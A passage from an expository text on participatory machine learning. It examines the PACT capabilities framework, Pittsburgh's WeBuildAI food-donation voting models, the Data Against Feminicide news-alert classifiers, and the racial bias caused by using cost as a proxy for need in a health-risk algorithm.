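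Next, the team asks what people want to be able to do, what matters most to the most vulnerable, whether any of these gains would lead to others, and whether the project's values match the community's. Researchers may want to stop elephant hunting in a place where people find it acceptable, and it is better to discover this before anyone writes software. After deployment, the team asks how the system has changed people's capabilities, including ones it was not supposed to affect. Predictive policing might reduce robberies and so give residents more freedom, or it might expose some of them to more police harassment. Bondi and colleagues want success judged by the community as well as by accuracy, but they admit that capabilities are hard to measure and endorse no particular method. PACT also includes a question about the role of AI researchers, who its creators think should share the work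 with social scientists without leaving it all to them.

The most demanding of these recommendations is that the community have the power to end the project. Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to have that power from the beginning, alongside the researchers and other partners, which takes PACT well beyond consultation. But the power covers only one partnership. If patients end their work with a university, the clinic can still buy a scheduler from a vendor that never consulted them. The researchers can also walk away, and they usually have less to lose.

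Critics say the capabilities approach pays too little attention to groups, institutions and power. Bondi and colleagues reply that what a person can do depends largely on group membership and institutions, and that the approach gives priority to the least powerful. The reply shows that the approach can describe an imbalance of power, but describing one is not enough to correct it. In PACT, researchers still have much of the responsibility for finding the community and starting the discussion.

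A more awkward problem for PACT is that people's wishes can adapt to bad conditions, so asking a community what it wants may produce the same modest answers as a survey. Nussbaum's fixed list of central capabilities avoids this, but Bondi and colleagues prefer to let communities choose. The problem gives them a reason to favour training in how AI works, because people who know what a scheduler could do may ask for more than reminders.

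### Durability

The fourth argument most directly supports technical training. Software still needs maintenance after visiting teams leave, so someone local has to be able to do it. Petti and colleagues reviewed English-language research and found wide agreement that local capacity-building makes projects last. This agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects with and without training would be. Still, trained staff kept the farmers' chatbot running after their university partner left.

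Maintaining a system takes less skill than building one. It also takes money for salaries and servers, which a training course does not provide. Petti and colleagues acknowledge that users may not want responsibility for maintenance, and recommend giving them the option to take it on, with technical support available.

Trained people may also leave for better-paid work, in which case the arguments from freedom and durability conflict. A graduate who moves abroad for a good job has more capabilities than before, but the project at home may have lost its only engineer. Training several people, and employing them through an organisation that can continue when any one of them leaves, reduces the damage but costs more.

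### The burden on participants

Participation takes time, often from people who have little of it. In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) critically examine their own work with organisations that oppose police brutality. They use "epistemic burden" to describe the load that privileged people place on marginalised groups by demanding that they explain their oppression. Participants give up time and share intimate experiences, often without pay. They may have to turn traumatic events into data before outsiders accept them as evidence. They spend their energy on educating researchers instead of on their own campaigns, and if the researchers act on what they learn, the researchers get the credit.

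Pay can make up for lost wages, but a small campaign still loses the evenings its only organiser spends in workshops. PACT requires some form of compensation, and its creators want anyone who significantly influences the design to be credited, as a co-author or in some other way.

A better reply is that training can reduce the burden over time, because nobody has to explain the neighbourhood to a local team. This works only if the community wanted the system. Otherwise, its members spend months studying for a purpose somebody else chose.

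Pierre and colleagues also object that participatory designers tend to see communities as "bereft", looking for what people lack and overlooking the practices and resources they already have. A project to bring machine learning to a poor district can easily make this mistake. If patients miss appointments because buses stop running too early, for example, teaching them statistics treats a transport problem as a lack of education.

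Offering people a skill implies that they lack it, but that is a bad reason to withhold it. Petti and colleagues suggest finding out what a community is already trying to achieve and supporting existing local initiatives where possible. The objection that training treats communities as deficient is much weaker when one of these initiatives has asked for the training.

### Elites and disagreement

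Training creates a small group that understands the system better than their neighbours. A course that requires a laptop and free evenings is likely to attract the upwardly mobile, as the Model Cities programme did. These trainees may then speak for people who never chose them. Decisions can become concentrated even without technical training. In Choksi and colleagues' project, one person at each of three organisations made the final decisions about its dataset, and only two of the three belonged to the disability community they represented.

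Talk of "the community" can hide such differences. Petti and colleagues point out that most groups have diverse concerns and their own power structures. Bondi and colleagues answer that each person's capabilities matter for their own sake, so a majority may not sacrifice the people beside the factory to raise overall welfare. With this principle, a team can decide whom to protect, but not what to do when two vulnerable groups want incompatible things. In that case, Bondi and colleagues accept that the project may have to end.

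The concern about trained members becoming an elite is a good reason to make them answerable to an organisation that can replace them. It does little to justify leaving technical knowledge with outsiders, who are also unelected and usually live somewhere else.

### When machine learning is the wrong answer

A machine learning course is based on the assumption that machine learning is useful, and people who have spent a year on one will naturally look for something to predict. Experienced researchers do this too. Møller's project aimed to design an algorithmic component for caseworkers' software. The caseworkers saw the problem as organisational, but the uses Møller describes are still software: a tool that displays the legally possible routes through a case, and perhaps a prediction of delays. The caseworkers may have wanted such software. Those in Flügge and colleagues' study saw value in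 AI that could help them argue for extra resources for a client. But researchers with a different brief might have asked whether the job centre needed simpler rules or more staff.

The best reply is that good training teaches people when not to use AI. A patients' association could start with the problem of missed appointments, compare a model that predicts them with a minibus that brings patients to the clinic, and study machine learning only if the model looked better. Members would then understand AI before anyone committed to building it, and could more easily defend a decision not to build it.

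People can refuse AI in several ways. Birhane and colleagues regard abstaining as a form of participation and cite a study of older adults who chose not to take part in a technology project. A group can withhold its data, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done. It can also reject the terms of a debate. Andrus and colleagues describe activists in Seattle who challenge the city's data-centred view of homelessness by sharing first-hand accounts, without compiling statistics of their own.

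Stopping a whole project is harder. Bondre points out that funding, institutional incentives and timetables are all built around delivering a technical product, so a decision not to build one threatens the interests that made the process possible. Funders could ease this pressure by paying for the inquiry first, and for software only if the community then asks for it.

### Participation and the law

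Even a firm refusal works only if the people deploying the system agree to respect it. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment rolled out an algorithm to predict long-term unemployment despite criticism from several experts in data law. Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and that neither they nor unemployed people saw clear value in it. More training might have helped caseworkers understand the prediction, but would not have given a job centre authority over a national agency.

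Birhane and colleagues warn that participation may replace democratic government and regulation. A law can bind companies that would never volunteer to consult anyone, and it protects people who have no time for workshops. Voters can also remove the politicians who passed it. Workshop participants have no comparable mandate, however well they understand the software. The law does not always help them take part, though. Bondre notes that the European Union's AI Act does not explicitly require participation in its provisions on risk management and on assessing the impact on people's rights.

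Democratic government does not fully solve the problem, since the Danish agency was part of a democratic government. Small or unpopular groups can lose every vote, and a national law cannot account for what the caseworkers at one job centre know. Law and participation work better together, as they did in the Scandinavian UTOPIA project. Workers who understand a system can make better use of their legal rights, and those who can build one can propose an alternative. Training cannot give workers these rights, which have to come from legislation or a contract.

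## Food donations in Pittsburgh: participants supply preferences

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, moves surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher decides which organisation gets the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher has to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose organisations that were convenient or that they had dealt with recently, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

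The charity wanted software that would reduce this workload and spread the food more evenly. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer districts would get less. The staff did not know how to balance these goals. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project that asked the people involved how to do it. The charity had already chosen the problem and university researchers built the system, so participants mainly influenced what the software should favour.

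### From choices to a model

To decide which factors were relevant, the researchers started with what donors, recipients, volunteers and staff had told them about fairness in an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017), which was written with the charity's involvement. From the factors these participants raised, the researchers selected those that were mentioned most often and had reliable data: travel time, the number of clients, local poverty, income and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food. They left out each organisation's type and address because these might have prompted biased choices.

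Each participant then spent an hour using a web application to choose which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. One recipient might be 40 minutes away in a very poor district and the other ten minutes away in a richer one. Participants judged 40 to 50 pairs, and 13 of them later judged 50 to 100 more.

From these choices the software learned a weight for each factor. A recipient's score, μ(x) = β·x, is found by multiplying each factor by the person's weight for it and adding the results. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A pantry with poverty of 0.8 and travel time of 0.9 scores 0.7, and a shelter with poverty of 0.3 and travel time of 0.2 scores 0.4. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model allows for random variation around each score. In the version taught by Procaccia (2026), in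 *Social Choice and AI*, the chance that she picks the pantry is Φ(0.7 − 0.4), or about 62%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training finds the weights that make her choices most likely. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted best and was the easiest to explain.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. They then compared this rule with the learned model, without knowing which was which, and looked at the cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched people's choices 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, across the 14 people tested, compared with 50% for guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one pantry employee to 56% for a volunteer whose own rule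 reached 80%. One shelter director chose his own rule even though the learned model predicted his answers better, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

### How the models vote

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy, meaning that software predicts how people would vote and counts the predictions.

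WeBuildAI uses the Borda count, which awards points by position. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points from three first places, B gets 7 from two first places and three second places, and C gets 2 from two second places. B wins because nobody ranks it last. This may suit a charity looking for a widely acceptable choice, but it overrules the majority who ranked A first. The result can also depend on an option that nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 3 points to 2, so whoever draws up the list of options can affect the winner.

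Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count because predictions contain errors. They proved that if one option is well ahead of another in average points, errors are very unlikely to reverse their order, and that the risk falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow the majority on every pair of options lack this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover a lead as small as B's, and it requires larger leads when the predictions are less accurate. Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%, which is higher than the 83% the models achieved on the new pairs.

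All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three employees and eight recipient organisations, each employee's model had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient's had 3. Participants reasoned that the staff understood the whole operation, but the software was also supposed to correct the staff's habits.

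The software shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with their scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Nearly all the participants wanted a person to make that decision. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies.

### Who took part and what changed

The 23 participants included three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but one were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The researchers paid them $10 an hour for up to five individual sessions, whereas most projects in the field ask people for their views only once.

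The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, so pantry and shelter staff represented their interests. However, clients could have a view on whether food should go first to districts without a grocery shop even if they did not understand dispatching. The researchers planned to include them in a later version.

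Lee and colleagues tested the system by running the 23 models on 1,760 real donations from March to August 2018 and comparing the results with the dispatchers' decisions. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation gets them all).

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
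| Donations to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and shortened the trips. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so software can reduce inequality without using anyone's preferences. Random choice would not favour poorer areas, though. The researchers did not test a formula written without participants, so the results cannot show how much participation contributed. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but not for recipients turning down donations.

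Participants said that being consulted made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. The staff learned that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations, and that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed. The team that built the system conducted the interviews behind these findings, and the interviewees had volunteered for the study. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but hundreds of recipient organisations never met them and would not have that reassurance.

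### What became of the system

Lee and colleagues built the interface into the charity's existing software and planned to deploy it next. In spring 2026, Procaccia, one of the researchers, was still teaching the case using only results from historical data.

In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, a non-profit that runs the platform 412 Food Rescue uses, released a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not had a donation recently. Food Rescue Hero's description includes no models of individual people and no voting. The research probably influenced the choice of factors, but the participants'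 models were apparently never used outside testing.

The tool also left out local food insecurity because the figures are patchy across the areas the platform serves. All the participants' models had favoured places with more poverty and less access to food. There may have been good practical reasons to drop this factor, but the project gave participants no way to insist on keeping it. The platform moved food to almost 3,000 non-profits in 2023, nearly all of which had no part in the Pittsburgh study.

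Early results are encouraging. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that more food was going to organisations that had previously received little, and Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations in the lowest quarter now receive twice as many donations. Ridge gives no comparison group, which matters because some organisations at the bottom in one period would have recovered anyway.

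Another member of the WeBuildAI team later worked on a system in Indiana that does not use participants' preferences. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the software, in use since April 2024, which matches lorry drivers carrying rejected loads with food banks. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food for the number of people it serves. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further on average than on their best route. The designers decided what counts as fair, though the rule is easy to understand and food banks can refuse loads.

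### What a ranking cannot express

Suppose all five voters in the Borda example would prefer the charity to buy another van, so that both A and B could get food. They cannot vote for this because the software only collects votes on who should receive the next donation, so B still wins. They also cannot ask the charity to aim for something else, such as the amount of food people eat instead of the number of donations delivered. This could matter a lot because organisations that accept more than they need throw the rest away.

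Delgado and colleagues point out that in social choice projects, technical experts often fix the options before anyone votes. Some critics call such limited choice "pseudo-participation". That term is too harsh for WeBuildAI, whose participants suggested factors and decided how much each should count, though only within the task the charity had set.

The problem arose in San Francisco, where families ranked state schools and an algorithm assigned places. Robertson and Salehi (2020) found in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that parents without a car or time to travel had fewer practical options because there were too few school bus routes. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they could not express this by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.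 The district voted in 2018 to redesign the system.

Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have fairly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI as an example. They also want people to discuss the goals and vote on the rules themselves. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) partly does this for public funding. A citizens' committee defines the categories that determine which projects can be funded, citizens vote, and each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget.

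Participants can also comment in their own words. 412 Food Rescue now uses *RescueLens*, which sorts volunteers' feedback with a large language model and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact. It caught 96% of the problems in a test set, although 29% of the comments it flagged were false alarms. Volunteers can propose changes, such as buying another van, but the staff do not have to adopt them.

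### Stand-ins for absent people

The best argument for the learned models is that nobody could vote on every donation. The test covered 1,760 donations in five months, with up to 380 eligible recipients. The models also give a volunteer with a few free hours the same say as one who could attend a meeting every week.

But a model preserves what someone thought at one time, and people's views changed during the study. One volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, then decided that size should not matter. An employee focused on travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic. Had the researchers used only her rule, the votes cast on her behalf would have reflected different priorities. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people update their models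 whenever they like, which would help those who notice a change and have time to respond.

Eight participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out before the session in which they would have chosen between their models. Their learned models still voted in the test. These models predicted answers held back from training with about 82% accuracy, but the participants had not chosen them as their representatives.

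Someone in a meeting can ask why a pantry keeps refusing food, change the planners' minds, as the Denver residents did in Arnstein's account, or walk out. A model of that person's preferences can only rank the options, and it has to rank them even when the person would have had no preference, which may be common. In *The urban right to AI*, Montréal residents compared images from a model trained on local preferences with images from the original model, and 1,100 of their 2,100 judgments were neutral. The thesis treats the neutral judgments as a reason for further discussion, whereas a Borda count would turn small differences in predicted scores into points.

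*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that when many contributors each supply a model, a system could combine the models' rankings as WeBuildAI does. For now, researchers assemble and run these systems themselves.

### Public rules for a chatbot

Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public rules for a chatbot, gave people more freedom in one respect, because they could write their own rules and vote. But Anthropic made the final decisions, including which rules to use.

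The charity also kept the final decision in the Pittsburgh design, but its dispatchers would have seen how each group ranked a recipient before overruling the ranking. A chatbot's answer doesn't show which rule shaped it or who voted for that rule.

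## Feminicide records in the Americas: activists define the categories

The charity set the task in Pittsburgh, and activists who record feminicide in the Americas had set their own long before researchers offered them software. Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women. Latin American activists and scholars introduced the term *feminicidio* to capture the state's role in these deaths through negligence or complicity.

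Official records of feminicide are poor. Some countries have no law on feminicide, and officials elsewhere often file the deaths as ordinary homicides. Four in ten records of female homicides lack the details needed to identify a femicide, such as the killer's relationship to the victim, according to *Understudied and underaddressed*. Activists respond with counterdata, which citizens gather to fill gaps in official records and challenge the institutions that left them. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes a Mexican database that an activist and geophysicist built from daily media reports. It covers killings since 2016 and shows that official figures are too low.

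Data Against Feminicide began in August 2019, according to Femicide Watch's *Data against femicide*. Its founders were Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Silvana Fumega of the Latin American Initiative for Open Data, and Helena Suárez Val, an activist who created the record Feminicidio Uruguay.

### What the activists wanted

For *Feminicide and counterdata production*, D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten activist groups in six countries about how they work. Most of the routine is slow. Activists search the web or wait for automated alerts, read the articles, and copy the details one by one into a spreadsheet. They then publish reports, maps or open databases. They have little time or money for this, and reading about violent deaths every day harms their mental health. In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues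 report that activists found reading article after article about the same killing especially exhausting.

The team built two tools with the two groups that became its main design partners. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, dates and any words the activist chooses. The other sends email alerts about possible cases. Many activists already used Google Alerts, so the new system kept that format but searched more sources, filtered out more irrelevant articles and grouped reports of the same death.

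The activists had chosen the underlying problem years earlier, and the project took on the part that software could speed up. Faster searching does not make a government investigate a death or publish better statistics. Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, which describes how they designed the project's datasets and models with activists.

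### How an article becomes an alert

A group sets up a project on a website by choosing search terms, a region and a language. Each day the system collects matching articles from Media Cloud, an academic archive that follows more than 60,000 online news sources, and from two other services. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, then scores each article from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be relevant. The system keeps articles that score above a threshold, normally 0.75. It uses headlines, dates and people's names and ages to cluster articles about the same killing, then emails the group a list of links.

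Dogan (2022) reports in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* that the pilot version of the classifier used logistic regression. Like the Pittsburgh models, this method adds up weighted features. It then converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a simplified example, every article might start at −1, with "stabbed" adding 1.3 and "husband" adding 1.2. An article containing both words would have a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the activists would receive it. An article with "stabbed" but not "husband" would have a probability of 0.57, so they would not receive it.

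The default English and Spanish models were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles. The pilot model correctly classified 81% of the 74 articles held back for testing, and it caught 93% of the relevant ones (its recall). It therefore made 14 mistakes, at least nine of which must have been false alarms. That balance is sensible because activists can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed article can leave a death out of the record.

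Filtering greatly reduces how much activists have to read. The search for Women Count USA, which records feminicides across the United States, matched more than 15,000 articles a day, and the classifier passed on just under 1% of them. For Mumalá, a group in Argentina, the search matched about 800 a day and the classifier passed on 9%. Mumalá still had about 70 articles a day to read, which is why the grouping matters.

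Activists still read the articles, decide whether a killing belongs in their records and enter the details themselves. Queen Mary University of London's *Brief 2 Data activism against feminicide* describes the tools as meant to "reduce, not replace" this labour. Full automation would save more time, but it would also copy the mistakes in the news. Newspapers often blame victims or treat each killing as an isolated crime, and activists have to infer what happened. Recording a case is also a way of remembering the person who died. However, activists can correct only the tools' false alarms, not the omission of an article that scored 0.57.

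### Changing the definition

The people who label the training articles decide which deaths the classifier is trained to detect. Activists disagree about which deaths count as feminicide, and so do governments. In the European Union, official data tend to include only killings by intimate partners, while D'Ignazio and colleagues also want to consider police violence against Black women and killings of LGBTQ+ people. The table applies a broad and a narrow definition to four imaginary articles.

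| Subject of the article | Label if any gender-related killing counts | Label if only killings by partners count |
|---|---|---|
| A husband kills his wife | Relevant | Relevant |
| A man kills a trans woman he has just met | Relevant | Not relevant |
| A police officer shoots a Black woman in her home | Relevant | Not relevant |
| A robber kills a male shopkeeper | Not relevant | Not relevant |

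Two of the four articles have different labels under the two definitions. A model trained on the narrow labels will give a high weight to words such as "husband" and classify reports of police shootings as irrelevant. If it matches the narrow labels on all four articles, its accuracy is 100%, yet it misses two of the three deaths that a group using the broad definition wants to record. Testing cannot reveal this gap because the test data use the same narrow labels, a problem that also occurs when arrests are used as a proxy for crime.

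Defining the labels is therefore a form of power, and it is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone evaluates the model. Yuce (2026) makes a related point in *Catherine D'Ignazio, Counting Feminicide*, a review of D'Ignazio's 2024 book about the activists. Yuce says the book treats data science as a political practice rather than a neutral technical tool.

In Data Against Feminicide, activists and researchers shared the power to define the categories. The lab and one of its design partners chose relevant and irrelevant articles for the pilot model, and other groups contributed examples. Groups that joined later inherited those choices. They can edit their search terms on the website, but they cannot use it to create the new labels and model that a new definition would require.

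One argument for a common definition is that without it, nobody can compare Argentina's total with Uruguay's, and a government can more easily dismiss both. *Feminicide & machine learning* (2020), an early paper from the project, presented standard definitions as a way to inform policy. A database can partly avoid the conflict by recording facts separately. The Mexican database records the killer's relationship to the victim and the type of femicide, so users can count cases in more than one way. A classifier allows less compromise, because an article it filters out never reaches the database.

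### Why the general model missed some killings

In spring 2021, seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks. Three in Latin America and one in the United States tracked all feminicides in their areas. The other three U.S. groups tracked killings of Black women, deaths of Black women involving police officers, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls.

The first four groups found several cases a week, including some they would otherwise have missed. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported 38 cases in a single week, from sources she had never seen. The other three sometimes received no relevant articles at all, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts took up more of their time. Each week the groups rated how far they agreed that the tools had made the work easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.86 for the groups tracking all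 feminicides, 2.83 for the group tracking killings of Black women, 2.75 for the one tracking deaths involving police, and 2.55 for the one tracking Indigenous women. Seven groups are too few for precise comparisons, but the low scores fit the problems the groups reported.

Dogan suggests several causes. The training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, and the general search terms may have excluded others before they reached the classifier. Journalists also often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans people, as Bhargava and colleagues point out, so the words a model would need are missing or wrong. If a report calls a trans woman a man, a model trained to detect women's deaths may well give it a low score.

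Better training examples can help with some of this, but journalists report fewer of these deaths, which leaves fewer articles for a classifier to find. Many Black and Indigenous news outlets also publish through Facebook, text-message groups or PDF files, which the system cannot collect. As a result, the software helped least with the groups whose cases were already hardest to find in the mainstream press.

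The team found the problem by holding focus groups and surveying the activists every week. The 81% accuracy score had not revealed it. Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures. In this case, they helped the team notice one early and gave the affected groups a chance to ask for something better.

### Narrower models

After the pilot, the team began building specialised models with two of the American groups. Suresh, Movva and colleagues describe repeatedly collecting and labelling articles of the kinds the model handled badly, and reconsidering who the word "feminicide" included. They evaluated the results with activists as well as with numerical scores.

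Some of the new models work in two stages. To find killings of women by police, one model learns from all the articles to recognise police violence. A second learns only from articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other cases. This makes the second model's task easier. A general model might learn that the word "police" is a poor indicator of relevance, since police appear in almost any report of a killing. The second model can ignore that word and rely on what distinguishes the deaths the group wants to record.

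Bhargava and colleagues report that in early evaluations, a much higher fraction of the articles these models returned were relevant. This would have spared the activists much of the irrelevant reading they had complained about. It does not establish that the models found more of the deaths, because a model can also raise this fraction by returning only the articles most likely to be relevant. To measure how many deaths the models missed, the team would need a fuller list of killings than the news provides, and the activists do this work because no such list exists.

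The project later added other languages. According to Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, five Brazilian organisations took part in labelling workshops and tested Portuguese models, and Femicide Count Kenya helped design a Swahili one. The Data Against Feminicide user guide now lists English, Spanish, Portuguese and Swahili, and warns that the models may work poorly outside the regions whose news they were trained on. For example, an activist could use the English model to search the press in Iran, but it was trained mostly on American and Canadian reports.

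### Negotiating the labels

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, describe a newer project that gave more people a say in the labels. The labels marked harmful practices in journalism about gender-related killings, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as explaining the wider problem. The team hoped to explore tools for better reporting, with or without AI. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, many of them activists or journalists.

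The researchers drafted the categories from existing guidelines and asked participants to change them. Participants added the use of the passive voice to excuse the killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. They also pointed out that the English example "passionate outburst" had been badly translated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a phrase with a long history of excusing men who kill women. Other disputes had no obvious answer, such as whether an article should give the exact location of the crime.

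The team abandoned a single scheme and held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached a practical agreement for a particular use, which Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus". One group explained that mentioning machete blows can stigmatise people in the Caribbean, and refined a category to cover such details. Agreement was harder in the English workshop, whose members came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. The participants shared feminist commitments, so a group with deeper conflicts might not reach even a tactical consensus.

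Participants had less control over the terms of their work. The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion, and 28 people who later labeled articles on their own received $40 to $190. The researchers set these amounts without consulting participants, partly because the budget left little to negotiate, and some payments arrived late.

In a feedback survey, all respondents said they had gained knowledge relevant to their own work. The workshops taught them how AI systems are developed and gave them practice in labelling. This is useful for judging a system but not enough to build one. Some doubted that anyone should build a tool. One participant hoped the process would teach people to read the news critically, so that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary".

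### What the activists could keep

Data Against Feminicide does not collect or combine the groups' records, so each group keeps its own database and decides what goes into it. But the research team at MIT and Northeastern University runs the alert system on its own servers, and the team's technical members maintain it, according to Bhargava and colleagues. Ars Electronica lists the US National Science Foundation, two universities and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data as supporters. In terms of Delgado and colleagues' four modes, the activists collaborated on the tool and owned the records it helped them make.

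The service is free, but the groups depend on the people who run it. When Media Cloud failed in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts delivered no content for more than three months and many groups stopped using them. Groups also have to ask the project team to add a missing news source. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the system inside universities leaves long-term questions about ownership and responsibility unanswered.

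Activists learned to write precise searches and helped label articles, while the university team trained the models. Some of the code is open source, but running the whole system requires an engineer, servers and access to news archives, one of which charges a fee. If the alert service shut down, the activists would still have their records and their own definitions of feminicide, but they would have to go back to searching by hand.

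## Racial bias in medical diagnosis: participants model the problem

A small group recruited through Data for Black Lives, an American network of activists, organisers and engineers, worked on a simulation of racial bias in medical diagnosis. They were modelling a problem, whereas researchers in the Pittsburgh and feminicide projects built software for a task that somebody had already defined. The simulation project's three organisers did most of the technical work, but participants changed the question it was designed to answer. An error in a widely used health algorithm shows how much the choice of question can matter.

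### Spending as a proxy for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to find those who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical commercial product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

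The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They generally do, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients struggle to get to appointments because of transport, work or child care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive.

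A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If the software had given equally sick patients the same score, the Black share of the group above the threshold would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this bias, because patients with the same score went on to cost about the same regardless of race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check as a measure, since it reliably records how much care people use. Doctors had some discretion over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

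The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

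Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and the researchers suggested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) treat the case as evidence that developers can sometimes prevent such bias by choosing the target more carefully.

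Researchers found the error and worked out the correction without help from patients. But in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) think that Black Americans with experience of the health system would probably have prevented the error if they had helped define the problem. This is plausible, because anyone who has gone without treatment knows that a small medical bill doesn't prove good health. However, nobody has tested it, and patients could not have measured the gap without the hospital's records. They would have been most useful before the launch, when one sceptical question about spending might have led the developers to check.

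### Drawing the causes of a problem

Martin and colleagues propose community-based system dynamics to raise such questions early. System dynamics is a method of modelling how a problem develops over time. Jay Forrester devised it in the 1950s to explain swings in companies' inventories and orders, and later applied it to cities. According to the same team's longer paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), critics objected that the city model reflected Forrester's assumptions and neglected those of residents. Practitioners responded by building models with the people concerned. The community-based version also aims to teach those people to use the method on their own.

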